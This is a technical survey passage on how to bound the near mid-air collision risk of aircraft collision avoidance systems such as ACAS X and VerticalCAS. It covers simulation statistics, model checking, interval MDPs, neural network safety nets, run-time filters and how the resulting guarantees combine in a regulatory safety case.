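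Even a very rare NMAC of this kind is worth repairing if the repair does no harm elsewhere. Blocking the last advisory before the NMAC may not be enough, since in B the harmful turn begins 54 seconds earlier. Retraining changes the policy everywhere. Kresse and colleagues work back through a failed analysis to the latest moment at which another action has a safe continuation. They change the controller only in the affected cells, then repeat the analysis. So far they have tested this on car and docking tasks, not aircraft. The method requires a controller that gives one action throughout each cell, as Bak and Tran's rounded system does. If the search finds no repair, it returns "unknown", because the failure may again come from the bounds.

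## Bounding the probability of a near miss

A backward search or a stress test can show that an NMAC is possible, but not how likely it is. The simplest way to estimate its probability is to simulate many encounters drawn from a probability model and count the NMACs.

### Counting near misses in simulation

Suppose that n independent simulated encounters produce no NMAC. If the true probability per encounter is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Any larger p would make the result less than 5% likely, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand encounters without an NMAC give a bound of 0.3%, and a bound of one in a billion requires about three billion. If one of the n encounters produces an NMAC, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

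The 95% means that an engineer who applied the rule to many systems would set the bound too low for at most about one in twenty of them. To say how probable it is that this particular system's p lies below some figure, the engineer also needs a prior, a statement of which values of p were plausible before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, point out that priors meant to be neutral can give different bounds. A prior that treats all values of p as equally likely gives 3/n again, while the Jeffreys prior, also common, gives about 1.9/n. They recommend basing the prior on real knowledge, and warn that a deliberately cautious bound can backfire when used in a later calculation.

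When simulations produce NMACs, the number of runs needed depends on the desired precision. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, simulated 38.8 million encounters to estimate that an early ACAS X table had an NMAC probability between 2.48 and 2.58 in 10,000.

All these figures hold only for the encounter model that generated the runs. In their 2025 review, Katz and colleagues describe the usual model as a pair of Bayesian networks, which are probability models that record how variables depend on one another. One network generates the starting state, and the other generates each second's behaviour from the previous second's. For new types of aircraft, there may be too little data to fit either network, so experts have to supply the probabilities. Suppose that one real encounter in 10,000 is of a kind the model never generates,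 and that the system fails in half of those. The real NMAC rate is then at least one in 20,000 encounters, even if billions of simulated runs produce no NMAC. Blom, Hernandez Medel and colleagues write that existing validation methods for collision-avoidance systems reflect sensor noise and pilot variability only to a limited extent.

### Simulating dangerous encounters more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by making dangerous events more common in the simulator and then correcting for the change. If a run has probability P(x) in the encounter model and Q(x) in the altered simulator, an NMAC in that run counts as P(x)/Q(x) of an NMAC.

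Consider again the one-in-a-million sequence of ten upward accelerations by the intruder, each with probability 0.25, and suppose that an NMAC happens whenever this sequence occurs and never otherwise. If the altered simulator draws an upward acceleration with probability 0.9, about 35% of simulations end in an NMAC, and each of these is weighted by (0.25/0.9)¹⁰, or 2.7 millionths. A thousand simulations then estimate the true probability, 0.95 in a million, with a relative standard error of about 4%. Ordinary simulation would need about 560 million runs for the same precision.

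The estimate can be too low if there is a second route to an NMAC that the altered simulator rarely samples. Suppose that ten downward accelerations in a row also cause an NMAC, which doubles the true probability to 1.9 in a million. If the altered simulator draws a downward acceleration with probability 0.05, it produces that sequence about once in ten trillion runs. The thousand runs will still give an estimate of 0.95 in a million with a standard error of 4%, and nothing in the output will look wrong. An engineer who knew of both routes could bias half of the runs upward and half downward, but finding the routes is most of the difficulty.

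The cross-entropy method adapts the simulator over several rounds, refitting it each time to the runs that came closest to failure. Long encounters remain hard to handle this way. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023, *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*), so the correction is also a product, and over 40 steps it can vary so much that a few runs dominate the estimate. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) argue in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that existing methods do not scale to such problems. They propose an adaptive method that biases its sampling according to the current state, though it still produces an estimate rather than a guarantee.

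### Adding up every sequence

Probabilistic model checking does without sampling. It uses the same backward calculation that produced the logic table, but with the policy fixed and probabilities in place of costs:

P(s) = Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) × P(s′)

P(s) is the probability of an NMAC from state s, and equals 1 if s is itself an NMAC. This formula gives the NMAC probabilities in the toy example, such as 0.0625 and 0.375 from h = 0. It includes every sequence of events in the model, however improbable, and gives a probability for every starting state.

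Von Essen and Giannakopoulou applied it to an early ACAS X table, which they rebuilt from published descriptions because they had no access to the current one. From the worst starting state, 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation, the probability of an NMAC was 6.92 in 10,000. The probability fell to 2.3 in 100 million when they counted only encounters in which the pilot responded to every advisory at once. This restriction favours encounters with few or no advisories, so the second figure probably somewhat understates the risk for a pilot who always responds at once. That bias could hardly explain a 30,000-fold difference, though, so nearly all of the risk in this model comes from pilots responding slowly.

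They also examined the late notch, where the policy gives no advisory even though the aircraft may be about to collide. The chance of ever reaching a state with no advisory and more than a 10% chance of an NMAC was 0.3% from the worst starting state. A later study, *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (2016), calculated NMAC probabilities and the most likely sequences leading to NMACs for all states of a similar model, and checked many of its findings against more detailed simulations.

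These calculations are exact for the grid, but an aircraft's next state can fall between grid points. The program then divides that state's probability among the surrounding points. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou's results for a single table, averaged over starting states, show how much this matters.

| Method | NMACs per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| Model checking, grid twice as fine as the table's | 4.85 |
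| Model checking, five times as fine in vertical rate and ten times in altitude | 2.90 |
| Simulation without a grid | 2.48 to 2.58 |

The coarse grid overstates the risk, probably because dividing the probability across its points spreads the aircraft out more than their real motion does. Overstating the risk is safer than understating it, but nothing guarantees that the grid will always overstate it.

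### From grid points to cells

In their 2021 paper, Katz and colleagues turned the calculation into a guarantee for neural networks. They work with cells, using the verifier's list of possible advisories for each one and starting from cells that are small only where the advisory changes. Every choice that the cells leave open goes to the worst case:

P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σ pᵢ × max over c′ in Cᵢ of P(c′)

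A(c) is the list of possible advisories in cell c. The sum runs over the possible outcomes of the next second, such as each combination of accelerations, and pᵢ is the probability of outcome i. Because the aircraft could start anywhere in the cell, outcome i leads to a region that may touch several cells, which form the set Cᵢ. The formula assigns all of pᵢ to the cell in Cᵢ with the highest P. Cells that overlap an NMAC have P = 1.

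The result may overestimate the probability of a near miss but cannot underestimate it, for the same reason that rounding up to whole cells in reachability analysis cannot produce a false proof.

This example works through one update by hand. Suppose the intruder's vertical rate is fixed and the previous advisory was DES1500. In this model, the pilot responds to the previous advisory during the coming second, accelerating downward at g/3 with probability 0.5, downward at g/2 with probability 0.3, and upward at g/3, the wrong way, with probability 0.2. The verifier cannot rule out either DES1500 or COC as the new advisory. The pilot responds to the new advisory only in the following second, so it does not affect where the aircraft go in this one, but the bounds that apply afterwards depend on it. The bounds below are invented.

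| Pilot's acceleration | Probability | Bounds of the next cells, DES1500 | Bounds of the next cells, COC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downward, g/3 | 0.5 | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Downward, g/2 | 0.3 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Upward, g/3 | 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

Taking the highest figure in each range gives

DES1500: 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.066

COC: 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.125

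so the bound for the cell is 0.125, even if the network advises COC only in one corner of it.

The spread of the figures shows where the calculation is losing precision. Under COC, the wrong-way outcome leads to cells with bounds from 0.10 to 0.30, a spread of 0.20. The program splits a cell if the largest such spread exceeds a threshold. It also splits a cell, and reruns the verifier on the pieces, if the results for different advisories are too far apart (here they differ by 0.059). Suppose the verifier then rules out COC in one half, and the wrong-way outcome from that half reaches only cells with bounds of 0.10 or less. The bound for that half drops to 0.02 + 0.006 + 0.02 = 0.046.

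### The bounds for VerticalCAS

Katz and colleagues first had the intruder descend at a fixed 90 ft/s (5,400 ft/min). Early experiments had suggested this would be a difficult case. The last column gives the highest bound for any cell at τ = 40 seconds.

| Splitting during the calculation | Cells | Time on 5 cores | Bound on NMAC probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| Spread between next cells above 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
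| Spread between next cells above 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| Spread between next cells above 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| The same, and spread between advisories above 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

The networks and the aircraft are the same in every row, so the bound falls from 1.0 to 0.0268 only because the calculation is less conservative. Without splitting, the errors from rounding to the worst cell accumulate over 40 seconds until the calculation predicts an NMAC that no aircraft would fly into. Splitting by advisory takes four times the computing time and lowers the bound by only 12%, probably because the initial cells already follow the boundaries between advisories. Using the smallest allowed cell size everywhere would have required 236 million cells.

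With the intruder's rate free to vary, the calculation took about ten days on nine cores. The probability of an NMAC is at most 0.0473 when both aircraft start in level flight, 0.0462 if the ownship is climbing at 60 ft/s, and 0.0437 if both aircraft are. The highest bound for any starting cell is 0.0605. In that cell, the ownship is descending at almost 100 ft/s, the model's limit, and the intruder is about 660 ft below it, descending at 78 ft/s.

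For comparison, Katz and colleagues ran ordinary model checking on the original table and simulated the network 1,000 times from each of a set of starting points. Both methods found the danger in the same places as the bounding method. The bounds for the network were slightly higher than the estimates for the table, and never below either set of estimates. Early in the work, the bounding method also exposed a bounds error in how the networks' policy was generated, which Katz and colleagues think they might otherwise have missed.

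The upper bound of 0.0473 needs to be compared with the probability of a near miss without the system. In this model, an ownship without an advisory accelerates up or down at g/3 about two-thirds of the time. After 40 seconds, the random accelerations of both aircraft give their relative altitude a standard deviation of about 1,360 ft. If the aircraft start in level flight at the same altitude and the system never alerts, they have about a 6% chance of ending up within 100 ft of each other vertically. The bound therefore guarantees a reduction of only about a fifth, though the true reduction may well be much larger. Anyone who quotes such a bound should also give the probability without the system.

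### Manoeuvres that last

Katz and colleagues describe their pilot model as conservative, and its one-second lag and frequent wrong-way responses support that. But the model draws the pilot's acceleration independently every second, whereas a real pilot who has misread an advisory may keep acting on the mistake. In the model, the chance of ten wrong-way seconds in a row is only 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

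The model of the intruder has the same weakness. It includes the intruder's vertical rate, so it can represent a steady climb, but each second's acceleration is upward, downward or zero with equal probability, regardless of the previous one. Pilots accelerate upward for several seconds whenever a controller clears them to a higher altitude, yet under the model the probability of ten upward accelerations in a row is one in 59,000. If the intruder instead repeated its last acceleration with probability 0.9 and otherwise switched to either of the other two with equal probability, each acceleration would still occur a third of the time. The chance of ten upward accelerations in a row, however, would be about one in eight, over 7,000 times as high. Distinguishing the two models therefore requires data on how long accelerations last, not just how often each occurs.

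Lasting accelerations also scatter the aircraft more widely, so fewer of them would meet by chance, and the bound may still hold. But proving the bound for one model does not establish it for the other.

Adding the missing memory to the state would fix this. Recording the intruder's last acceleration would triple the number of states, and recording both aircraft's last accelerations would multiply it by nine. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou's model already has some memory of this kind, because a pilot who starts to follow an advisory keeps following it.

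The calculation behind the bound assumes perfect sensors and a τ that falls by exactly one each second. It also counts an NMAC only at τ = 0, whereas Julian and Kochenderfer's proofs also cover aircraft that stay close horizontally after that moment.

### Bounding the probabilities too

Even a model with the right memory may have the wrong probabilities. In the toy example with an alert cost of 0.05, the NMAC probability of 0.0625 from h = 0 depends on the intruder following the ownship with probability 0.25 each second. If the true probability is 0.35, the risk is 0.1225 and the bound of 0.0625 is false.

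A robust Markov decision process replaces each exact probability with a set of possible ones, and the result is calculated for the worst choice from the set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a game against "nature", an imaginary opponent who chooses the probabilities. The simplest version is the interval MDP, which gives each probability a minimum and a maximum. If every interval has zero width, the result is an ordinary probabilistic guarantee. Wider intervals give more conservative bounds, and when they all run from 0 to 1, any possible NMAC gets a bound of 1, as in worst-case reachability.

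Finding nature's worst choice takes very little work. Give every outcome its minimum probability, then hand out what is left, starting with the most dangerous outcome and filling each to its maximum. In the cell calculation above, suppose that the wrong-way response has a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, the g/3 descent between 0.4 and 0.6, and the g/2 descent between 0.2 and 0.4. The minimums add up to 0.7. Of the remaining 0.3, the wrong-way response takes 0.2 and the g/3 descent takes 0.1. Under COC, the bound becomes

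0.3 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.15

instead of 0.125. The increase is modest for one second, but it compounds over 40.

Intervals can also account for uncertainty about where in a cell the aircraft are. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) uses interval MDPs in this way to represent continuous random systems with a finite number of states. It notes that the probabilistic model checkers PRISM and Storm can solve interval MDPs. Collision avoidance models may still be too large for these tools. In 2014, von Essen and Giannakopoulou gave up on analysing a simplified ACAS X model in PRISM and wrote their own program.

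The main weakness of interval MDPs is that nature can choose differently in every state. Take the toy policy that never alerts, starting at h = 0 with two seconds left. Let the intruder stay level with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and drift each way with a probability between 0.15 and 0.35. With one second left, the worst NMAC probability is 0.6 at h = 0 and 0.35 at h = ±1. A second earlier, nature again makes staying level as likely as possible, which gives

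0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.50

No intruder with one fixed set of probabilities is that dangerous. The most dangerous one stays level with probability 0.6 and drifts each way with probability 0.2, which gives an NMAC probability of 0.44, compared with 0.375 under the exact probabilities. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) illustrates the same problem with a drone flying between obstacles. The wind may push the drone left or right, but a policy computed from an interval MDP has to guard against both.

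Letting nature change its choice every second has the advantage that the bound also covers intruders with a memory, as long as each second's probabilities stay within the intervals regardless of what happened before. To cover the intruder that repeats its acceleration with probability 0.9, the intervals would have to reach 0.9. But nature could then choose 0.9 for the most dangerous acceleration every second, and every intruder would have a 0.35 probability of choosing it ten times in a row, compared with about 0.13 in the model with memory.

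Researchers have tried to restrict the worst-case probabilities while keeping the calculation fast. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) covers several such models, including one named after the saying that lightning does not strike twice, in which the probabilities can differ from their expected values in only a limited number of states. Such problems are often much harder to solve, because the worst-case probabilities in different states depend on one another.

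For pilots, a simpler option may be enough. Suilen and colleagues describe multi-environment MDPs, in which one of a few complete models applies from start to finish. One model could describe a pilot who responds promptly, another a pilot who responds weakly, and a third a pilout who goes the wrong way and doesn't correct it. Choosing the best policy for such a mixture is difficult, but checking an existing policy takes only one model-checker run per pilot type. If the near-miss bounds from some starting state are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.5 for these three types, and the types make up 75%, 20% and 5% of pilots, the overall bound is 0.0405. More than half of it comes from the 5% who go the wrong way, which a single averaged pilot model would not show.

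The intervals have to be estimated from data, and the estimates can be wrong. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, derive guarantees for intervals learned from samples, so the final guarantee has a confidence level as well as a probability. They also show that verification becomes harder when an interval includes zero, because the event may then be either possible or impossible. This complication affects requirements that extend over unlimited time, but not a calculation that stops after 40 steps.

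Two papers have used probability intervals for collision avoidance with noisy sensors, but to compute new policies rather than check a network. In *Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization* (2020), the aircraft example timed out with both narrow (0.90 to 0.95) and wide (0.75 to 0.95) intervals. Later that year, *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* reported policies computed within minutes for a different aircraft model. That model gives the pilot a probability of 0.70 to 0.90 of being responsive, and its widest interval for the probability that the intruder accelerates in a given direction is 0.2 to 0.8. The policies are only locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve them.

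### The probability that one advisory is wrong

Some recent work on "probabilistic verification" of the ACAS Xu networks addresses a much narrower question. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the input to a network has random Gaussian errors and calculates guaranteed bounds on the probability that the output satisfies a property. This probability applies to one input at one moment, and the calculation does not model how the aircraft move.

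The method divides the possible inputs into boxes and uses a verifier to sort them into safe, unsafe and undecided. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability of a safe output, and one minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. The method keeps dividing the most probable undecided box until the undecided boxes have little total probability. It chooses where to cut by sampling points near the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs, which made it up to ten times as fast as a basic version of the same search.

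For example, the two-neuron network that alerts at x = 1 does so whenever x is between 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose that an alert is the safe output, and that the measured x is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the verifier has proved that the network always alerts between 0.6 and 1.4 and never alerts below 0.4 or above 1.6, the probability of an alert is between 0.58 and 0.77. The exact value is 0.68, and further cuts would narrow the bounds toward it.

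The probability of a wrong advisory does not convert easily into a risk per encounter. Suppose the network gives a wrong advisory with probability 0.001 each second. Over 40 seconds, the chance of at least one wrong advisory is at most 4%. A single wrong advisory may do no harm, but ten in a row may cause an NMAC. If sensor errors were independent from second to second, ten in a row would practically never happen. But in their 2025 review, Katz and colleagues note that errors in the bearing estimated from transponder replies are correlated over time, so one bad estimate can produce the same wrong advisory for many seconds.

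## Using both kinds of guarantee in a safety case

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Almost all the evidence for ACAS Xa came from simulation and flight tests. That evidence supports good estimates of risk, but neither a probabilistic nor a worst-case guarantee.

### What regulators accepted for ACAS Xa

Katz and colleagues describe the approval process in their 2025 review. The designers simulated each version against encounter models and took the results, chiefly risk ratios and alert rates, to committees run by RTCA and EUROCAE. Other organisations often ran their own evaluations. Once the committees agreed, RTCA published the standard, now DO-385A. It contains performance requirements, tests, and the logic itself, written as computer code. The FAA tells manufacturers how to build ACAS Xa equipment to this standard in a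 Technical Standard Order, TSO-C219. The FAA approves installation separately for each type of aircraft.

TSO-C219 took effect in February 2020. In a briefing that was online by May 2025, the FAA reported that nobody had applied for certification under it and that a revised order was in review.

The flight tests were small compared with the simulations. In two test campaigns, the developers flew 279 scripted encounters, all arranged to keep the aircraft safely apart. They used the tests to check the simulators, collect pilots' opinions and find faults. Katz and colleagues point out that such tests are not meant to show that a system meets its safety requirements, and these tests could not have done so. Even if the 279 encounters had been a random sample, completing them without an NMAC would have shown only that the probability of an NMAC was below about 1% per encounter. Airline pilots then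 flew with the system across the United States for nine months, mainly to learn whether its alerts were acceptable. The developers adjusted the traffic warnings and the tracking software as a result.

European organisations repeated much of the simulation with European traffic. They ran 17 computer simulations and one in real time, according to SESAR JU, the European air traffic research partnership. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, later simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours, using an encounter model fitted to more than 12 million flight hours of radar data (*European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report*, 2022). ACAS Xa gave 16% to 24% more safety benefit than TCAS when pilots followed their advisories, and about 47% more when one pilot did not. It also issued about 60% fewer advisories.

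TCAS did slightly better in some encounters, such as those between 5,000 and 13,500 ft in which both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system. EUROCONTROL still recommended accepting ACAS Xa, because the difference was only about a tenth of the overall benefit. Under a worst-case guarantee, a gain in one group of encounters cannot offset a loss in another. The 16% to 24% figure also assumes the standard pilot response, which many pilots do not achieve.

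Formal proof helped improve ACAS Xa during development. The conflicts Jeannin and colleagues found led the team to work on improving a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet. But the approval steps Katz and colleagues describe do not require a proof. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, has since proposed rules that would let aeroplanes carry either TCAS or ACAS Xa.

### Rules for learned components

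The standard specifies the logic exactly, so a manufacturer who replaced the table with a network would need a further argument. *Reluplex* (2017), which describes the verifier of that name, makes this point. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests cannot prove that a network has no faults between the tested points.

Europe's rules for such a safety case are still in draft. In November 2025, EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on how to show that AI in aviation is trustworthy. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply that framework to each area of aviation. EASA gives more detailed technical guidance in a concept paper, the second issue of which was published in March 2024. The draft third issue adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human supervision, and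 EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August.

Christensen and colleagues describe the concept paper as calling for both statistics and verification. One objective requires a numerical limit on how much worse a model may perform on inputs outside its training data. Others require checking the trained model and the version installed on the aircraft against written requirements. Developers must also show that the model behaves stably throughout its operating domain, including edge cases. Proof is one way to meet some of these objectives. According to the concept paper itself, the usual statistical limits are too loose for large networks.

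These objectives concern how well the model performs its intended function. If that function is to reproduce the table, a network could meet them and still allow every NMAC that the table allows. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) also asks how a developer will detect declining performance after deployment and how the evidence connects to the wider safety assessment. A claim about whole encounters belongs in that wider assessment.

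The FAA has also issued initial guidance. EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE are jointly preparing an industry standard, AS6983, which Christensen and colleagues still called "forthcoming" in 2026. They report that developers have shown machine learning compatible with existing assurance methods only for a few applications, and only up to level C, the middle of aviation's five levels of criticality. A collision-avoidance network would probably need a higher level, because a wrong advisory can cause a collision.

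### Falling back on the table

A safety net stores the table's advisory for every state where the network disagrees with the table, so developers need to prove little about the network.

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) proposed this for the turn advisories of ACAS Xu. It divided the states into boxes whose corners are grid points of the table. The network passes in a box if the table can also give every advisory that the network can give there. A fast verifier, DeepPoly, settled most boxes in about 15 minutes, and exact solvers took another 48 to 63 hours on the rest. Boxes that failed went into the safety net.

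The networks agreed with the table about 95% of the time. Christensen and colleagues report that the networks took up 122 to 218 MB and the safety nets less than 0.2 MB. But those safety nets cover only 304,000 boxes, with τ at zero and one pair of speeds. Letting the speeds vary raises the number of boxes to about 36.8 billion, so the published sizes do not show how large a complete safety net would be. Damour and colleagues justify fixing the speeds by saying that slower aircraft mostly get similar advisories. This claim needs checking, since most of the NMACs that Bak and Tran found in the Xu prototype involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder.

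Christensen and colleagues instead compared the network with the table at every grid point of HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. Their system first rounds each state to the nearest grid point, so the network never receives an unchecked input. The last two rows below are for comparison, and the final row is calculated at one byte per state.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid states the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
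| Networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Original table of scores | 40.6 MB | 1.22 GB |
| Table of best advisories only | about 2 MiB | about 35 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues report a nearly 1,000-fold reduction in memory for HorizontalCAS, but they measure it against the 4 GiB that a full ACAS X table needs. Their systems are only about eight and five times smaller than the tables the team compressed. Their networks also output only the best advisory, without reliable scores for the others. A plain list of the best advisory in each state holds the same information and takes up less memory than either system. Christensen and colleagues expect a more compact storage format to shrink the VerticalCAS system to about 20 MiB, which would make it somewhat smaller than the plain list.

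Binary decision diagrams can also compress the table exactly, without a network. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) turned each of five ACAS Xu tables into a chain of yes-or-no questions about the state, storing identical branches only once. Each table shrank from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB and still gives the same advisory at every grid point. Part of the saving comes from dropping the scores. Boniol and colleagues estimate that a fair comparison is with about 94 MB per table, which is still more than 30 times larger than the diagrams. On small embedded computers, the diagrams gave an advisory in 3 to 7 microseconds on average.

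Boniol and colleagues also tested five of the older ACAS Xu networks against the tables. The networks matched the tables in 92% to 99% of the states with no alert, but in only 57% to 70% of those that needed a turn. Some of this gap may be because the networks copy an early prototype and the tables may be a later version. Even so, an average over all states hides the errors that matter most. Four of the ten benchmark properties for these networks also failed on at least one of the tables, so a developer cannot promise both that a network obeys all ten properties and that it matches the tables exactly.

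ACAS X uses the scores for more than picking the best advisory, so dropping them removes information that other parts of the system use. A network trained on the scores can still supply them, but a safety net that compares only the best advisories does not guarantee that the other scores are right. So far, the exact methods suit a system that handles one intruder at a known position and adds no online costs.

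All of these methods let a reviewer apply a proof or probability bound for the table to the compressed system, provided the table and the compressed system use the same rounding. The methods do not correct faults in the table.

### Overriding an unsafe command

A run-time filter can correct some of those faults because it checks each command for safety instead of comparing it with the table. Only the filter then needs a proof, however unreliable the network is. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports the first flights of one such filter on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft, a modified F-16 called VISTA.

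Their filter uses the theory of control barrier functions, which describe a safe set of states by a number that stays positive inside it. Many times a second, the filter predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre immediately. In these flights, that was a level turn through 180 degrees. The smallest safety margin along the predicted path is m. The filter then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

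command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βm)

The constant β sets how early the filter starts to intervene. If β = 1, the backup manoeuvre has 5% of the control when the margin is 3 and 37% when it is 1. When the margin reaches zero, the backup has full control, and by definition it keeps the aircraft inside the limits from there.

In September 2024, a pilot flew 14 test points and tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft stayed between its floor of 18,700 ft and its ceiling of 22,700 ft. It exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g because the filter limited only the commanded force and the aircraft overshot the command. Near the floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control alternated between the pilot and the filter, and the filter began to act earlier than it needed to. Beside a forbidden area, the filter overrode the pilot almost completely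 for about 25 seconds.

Singletary and colleagues proved safety for a simplified aircraft, modelled as a point mass with no wind, and the g-force overshoots show that the real aircraft behaves differently. They did not test the filter against other aircraft, which they list as future work. That would be harder because an intruder moves, unlike a floor. The filter could guarantee that a backup manoeuvre is safe only by assuming limits on the intruder's motion, as the reachability proofs do.

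The safeable regions described earlier could serve as such a filter for advisories. The system would replace any advisory that left no later advisory able to prevent an NMAC. An airliner's pilot would still have to carry out the advisory, whereas VISTA's filter acts on the controls directly. The filter would also cause extra alerts and changes of advisory. A filter as strict as Jeannin and colleagues' check would override the ACAS X table at 2.3% of grid points, and one based on safeable regions would probably override it at fewer.

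### Adding the two guarantees

Suppose that a proof rules out NMACs whenever an encounter stays within a set of behaviours D. Let q be the probability that an encounter leaves D, and r the probability of an NMAC in the encounters that do. Every NMAC must then come from outside D, so

P(NMAC) = q × r ≤ q

The worst-case proof shows that no encounter that stays inside D ends in a near mid-air collision (NMAC), so the probability model has to cover only the encounters that leave D. If 1% of encounters leave D, the probability of an NMAC is at most 1% per encounter. If at most 5% of the encounters that leave D end in an NMAC, the probability is at most 0.05%.

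In the toy example with an alert cost of 0.05, the policy starts at h = 0 with two seconds left, and an NMAC occurs only if the intruder follows the ownship twice. Let D contain every encounter in which the intruder never follows the ownship. The proof then succeeds, but the intruder follows at least once with probability

q = 1 − 0.75² = 0.4375

This bound on the NMAC probability is useless because a policy that never alerts has a risk of only 0.375. The true probability is 0.0625, since encounters fall outside D with probability 0.4375 and one in seven of those ends in an NMAC.

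Choosing a D that also allows the intruder to follow once avoids the problem. The proof still succeeds, and this change alone lowers q to 0.0625. Limits on what happens over a whole encounter can therefore work much better than a limit on each second, which also has 40 chances to be broken in a 40-second encounter.

### A procedure for the reviewer

1. List the assumptions of each claim side by side: the version of the policy, the starting states, the limits on motion, the pilot's delay, the sensor errors and the definition of an NMAC. Two claims about different systems cannot be added. Julian and Kochenderfer's VerticalCAS proof, for example, covers only intruders in level flight, while the 2021 probability bound by Katz and colleagues covers different networks and counts an NMAC only at τ = 0.
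2. Check that the proof covers the policy that will fly, with its rounding, online costs and any safety net or filter.
3. List every way in which an encounter can leave D, and bound the probability of each over the whole encounter. Include starting states for which the proof failed, weighted by how often aircraft really meet that way.
4. For each departure, bound the probability that an NMAC follows. Use 1 if there is no evidence.
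5. Multiply, add up the results, and compare the total with the risk without the system.

The example below uses invented figures for an unmanned aircraft that automatically follows its collision avoidance system's advisories. Without the system, 2% of the aircraft's encounters would end in an NMAC.

| Departure from D | Probability per encounter | NMAC probability if it happens | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
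| Autopilot responds too slowly or weakly | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Intruder manoeuvres beyond the limits | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Position error exceeds the limit | 0.002 | 1 | 0.002 |
| System is not working | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.00002 |
| Total | 0.0131 | | 0.00312 |

The first column's total bounds q and guarantees only that the system removes about a third of the risk. The last column's total guarantees a risk ratio of at most 0.16. Adding the rows is valid even if the departures tend to happen together, because an encounter with two of them just counts twice. Position errors now contribute most of the bound, so the designer should either reduce them, prove safety for larger ones, or find out how often they lead to an NMAC.

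The second column is the easiest to get wrong because it must contain the NMAC probability among encounters that leave D, which may be far higher than the average in the encounter model. For example, an intruder that turns sharply near the ownship is both outside the limits and unusually dangerous. The 0.02 in the last row is right only if the system fails no more often in dangerous encounters than in others.

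Model checking can produce the final total directly. The reviewer adds a flag to each state for whether the encounter has ever left D, and counts only NMACs that occur after it has left. This at most doubles the number of states. Leaving out the other NMACs can also tighten a bound calculated with cells, because the proof shows that any NMAC reached without leaving D results only from rounding. The result still depends on the probability model, including its weakness with sustained manoeuvres.

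Traffic data would not reveal a mistake in the proof itself. Several verifiers have returned wrong results in competitions, so running a second, independent one is worth the extra work.

### Estimating q and monitoring it

An engineer can estimate q by counting how many recorded encounters leave D. If 12 out of 10,000 do, q is at most about 0.19% with 95% confidence. The combined claim then also has a 95% confidence level, however rigorous the proof is.

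The recordings have to include encounters with and without alerts. TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a message whenever they issue an advisory, and an FAA programme collects these messages together with radar tracks of the aircraft nearby. These data make it fairly easy to check how pilots respond. But the programme misses encounters with no advisory, in which an aircraft may break the limits assumed under "clear of conflict". EUROCONTROL also left out encounters where neither system alerted when it selected real encounters for its evaluation. Radar can also miss a brief acceleration between updates. An unmanned aircraft can log its own motion far more precisely than radar can, but not the intruder's.

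The value of q also depends on the policy. A pilot can respond too slowly only if the system issues an advisory, so a policy that alerts more often gives pilots more chances to leave D. Recordings of flights with TCAS therefore give only a first estimate for ACAS X, and an engineer should measure q again after any change to the alert cost.

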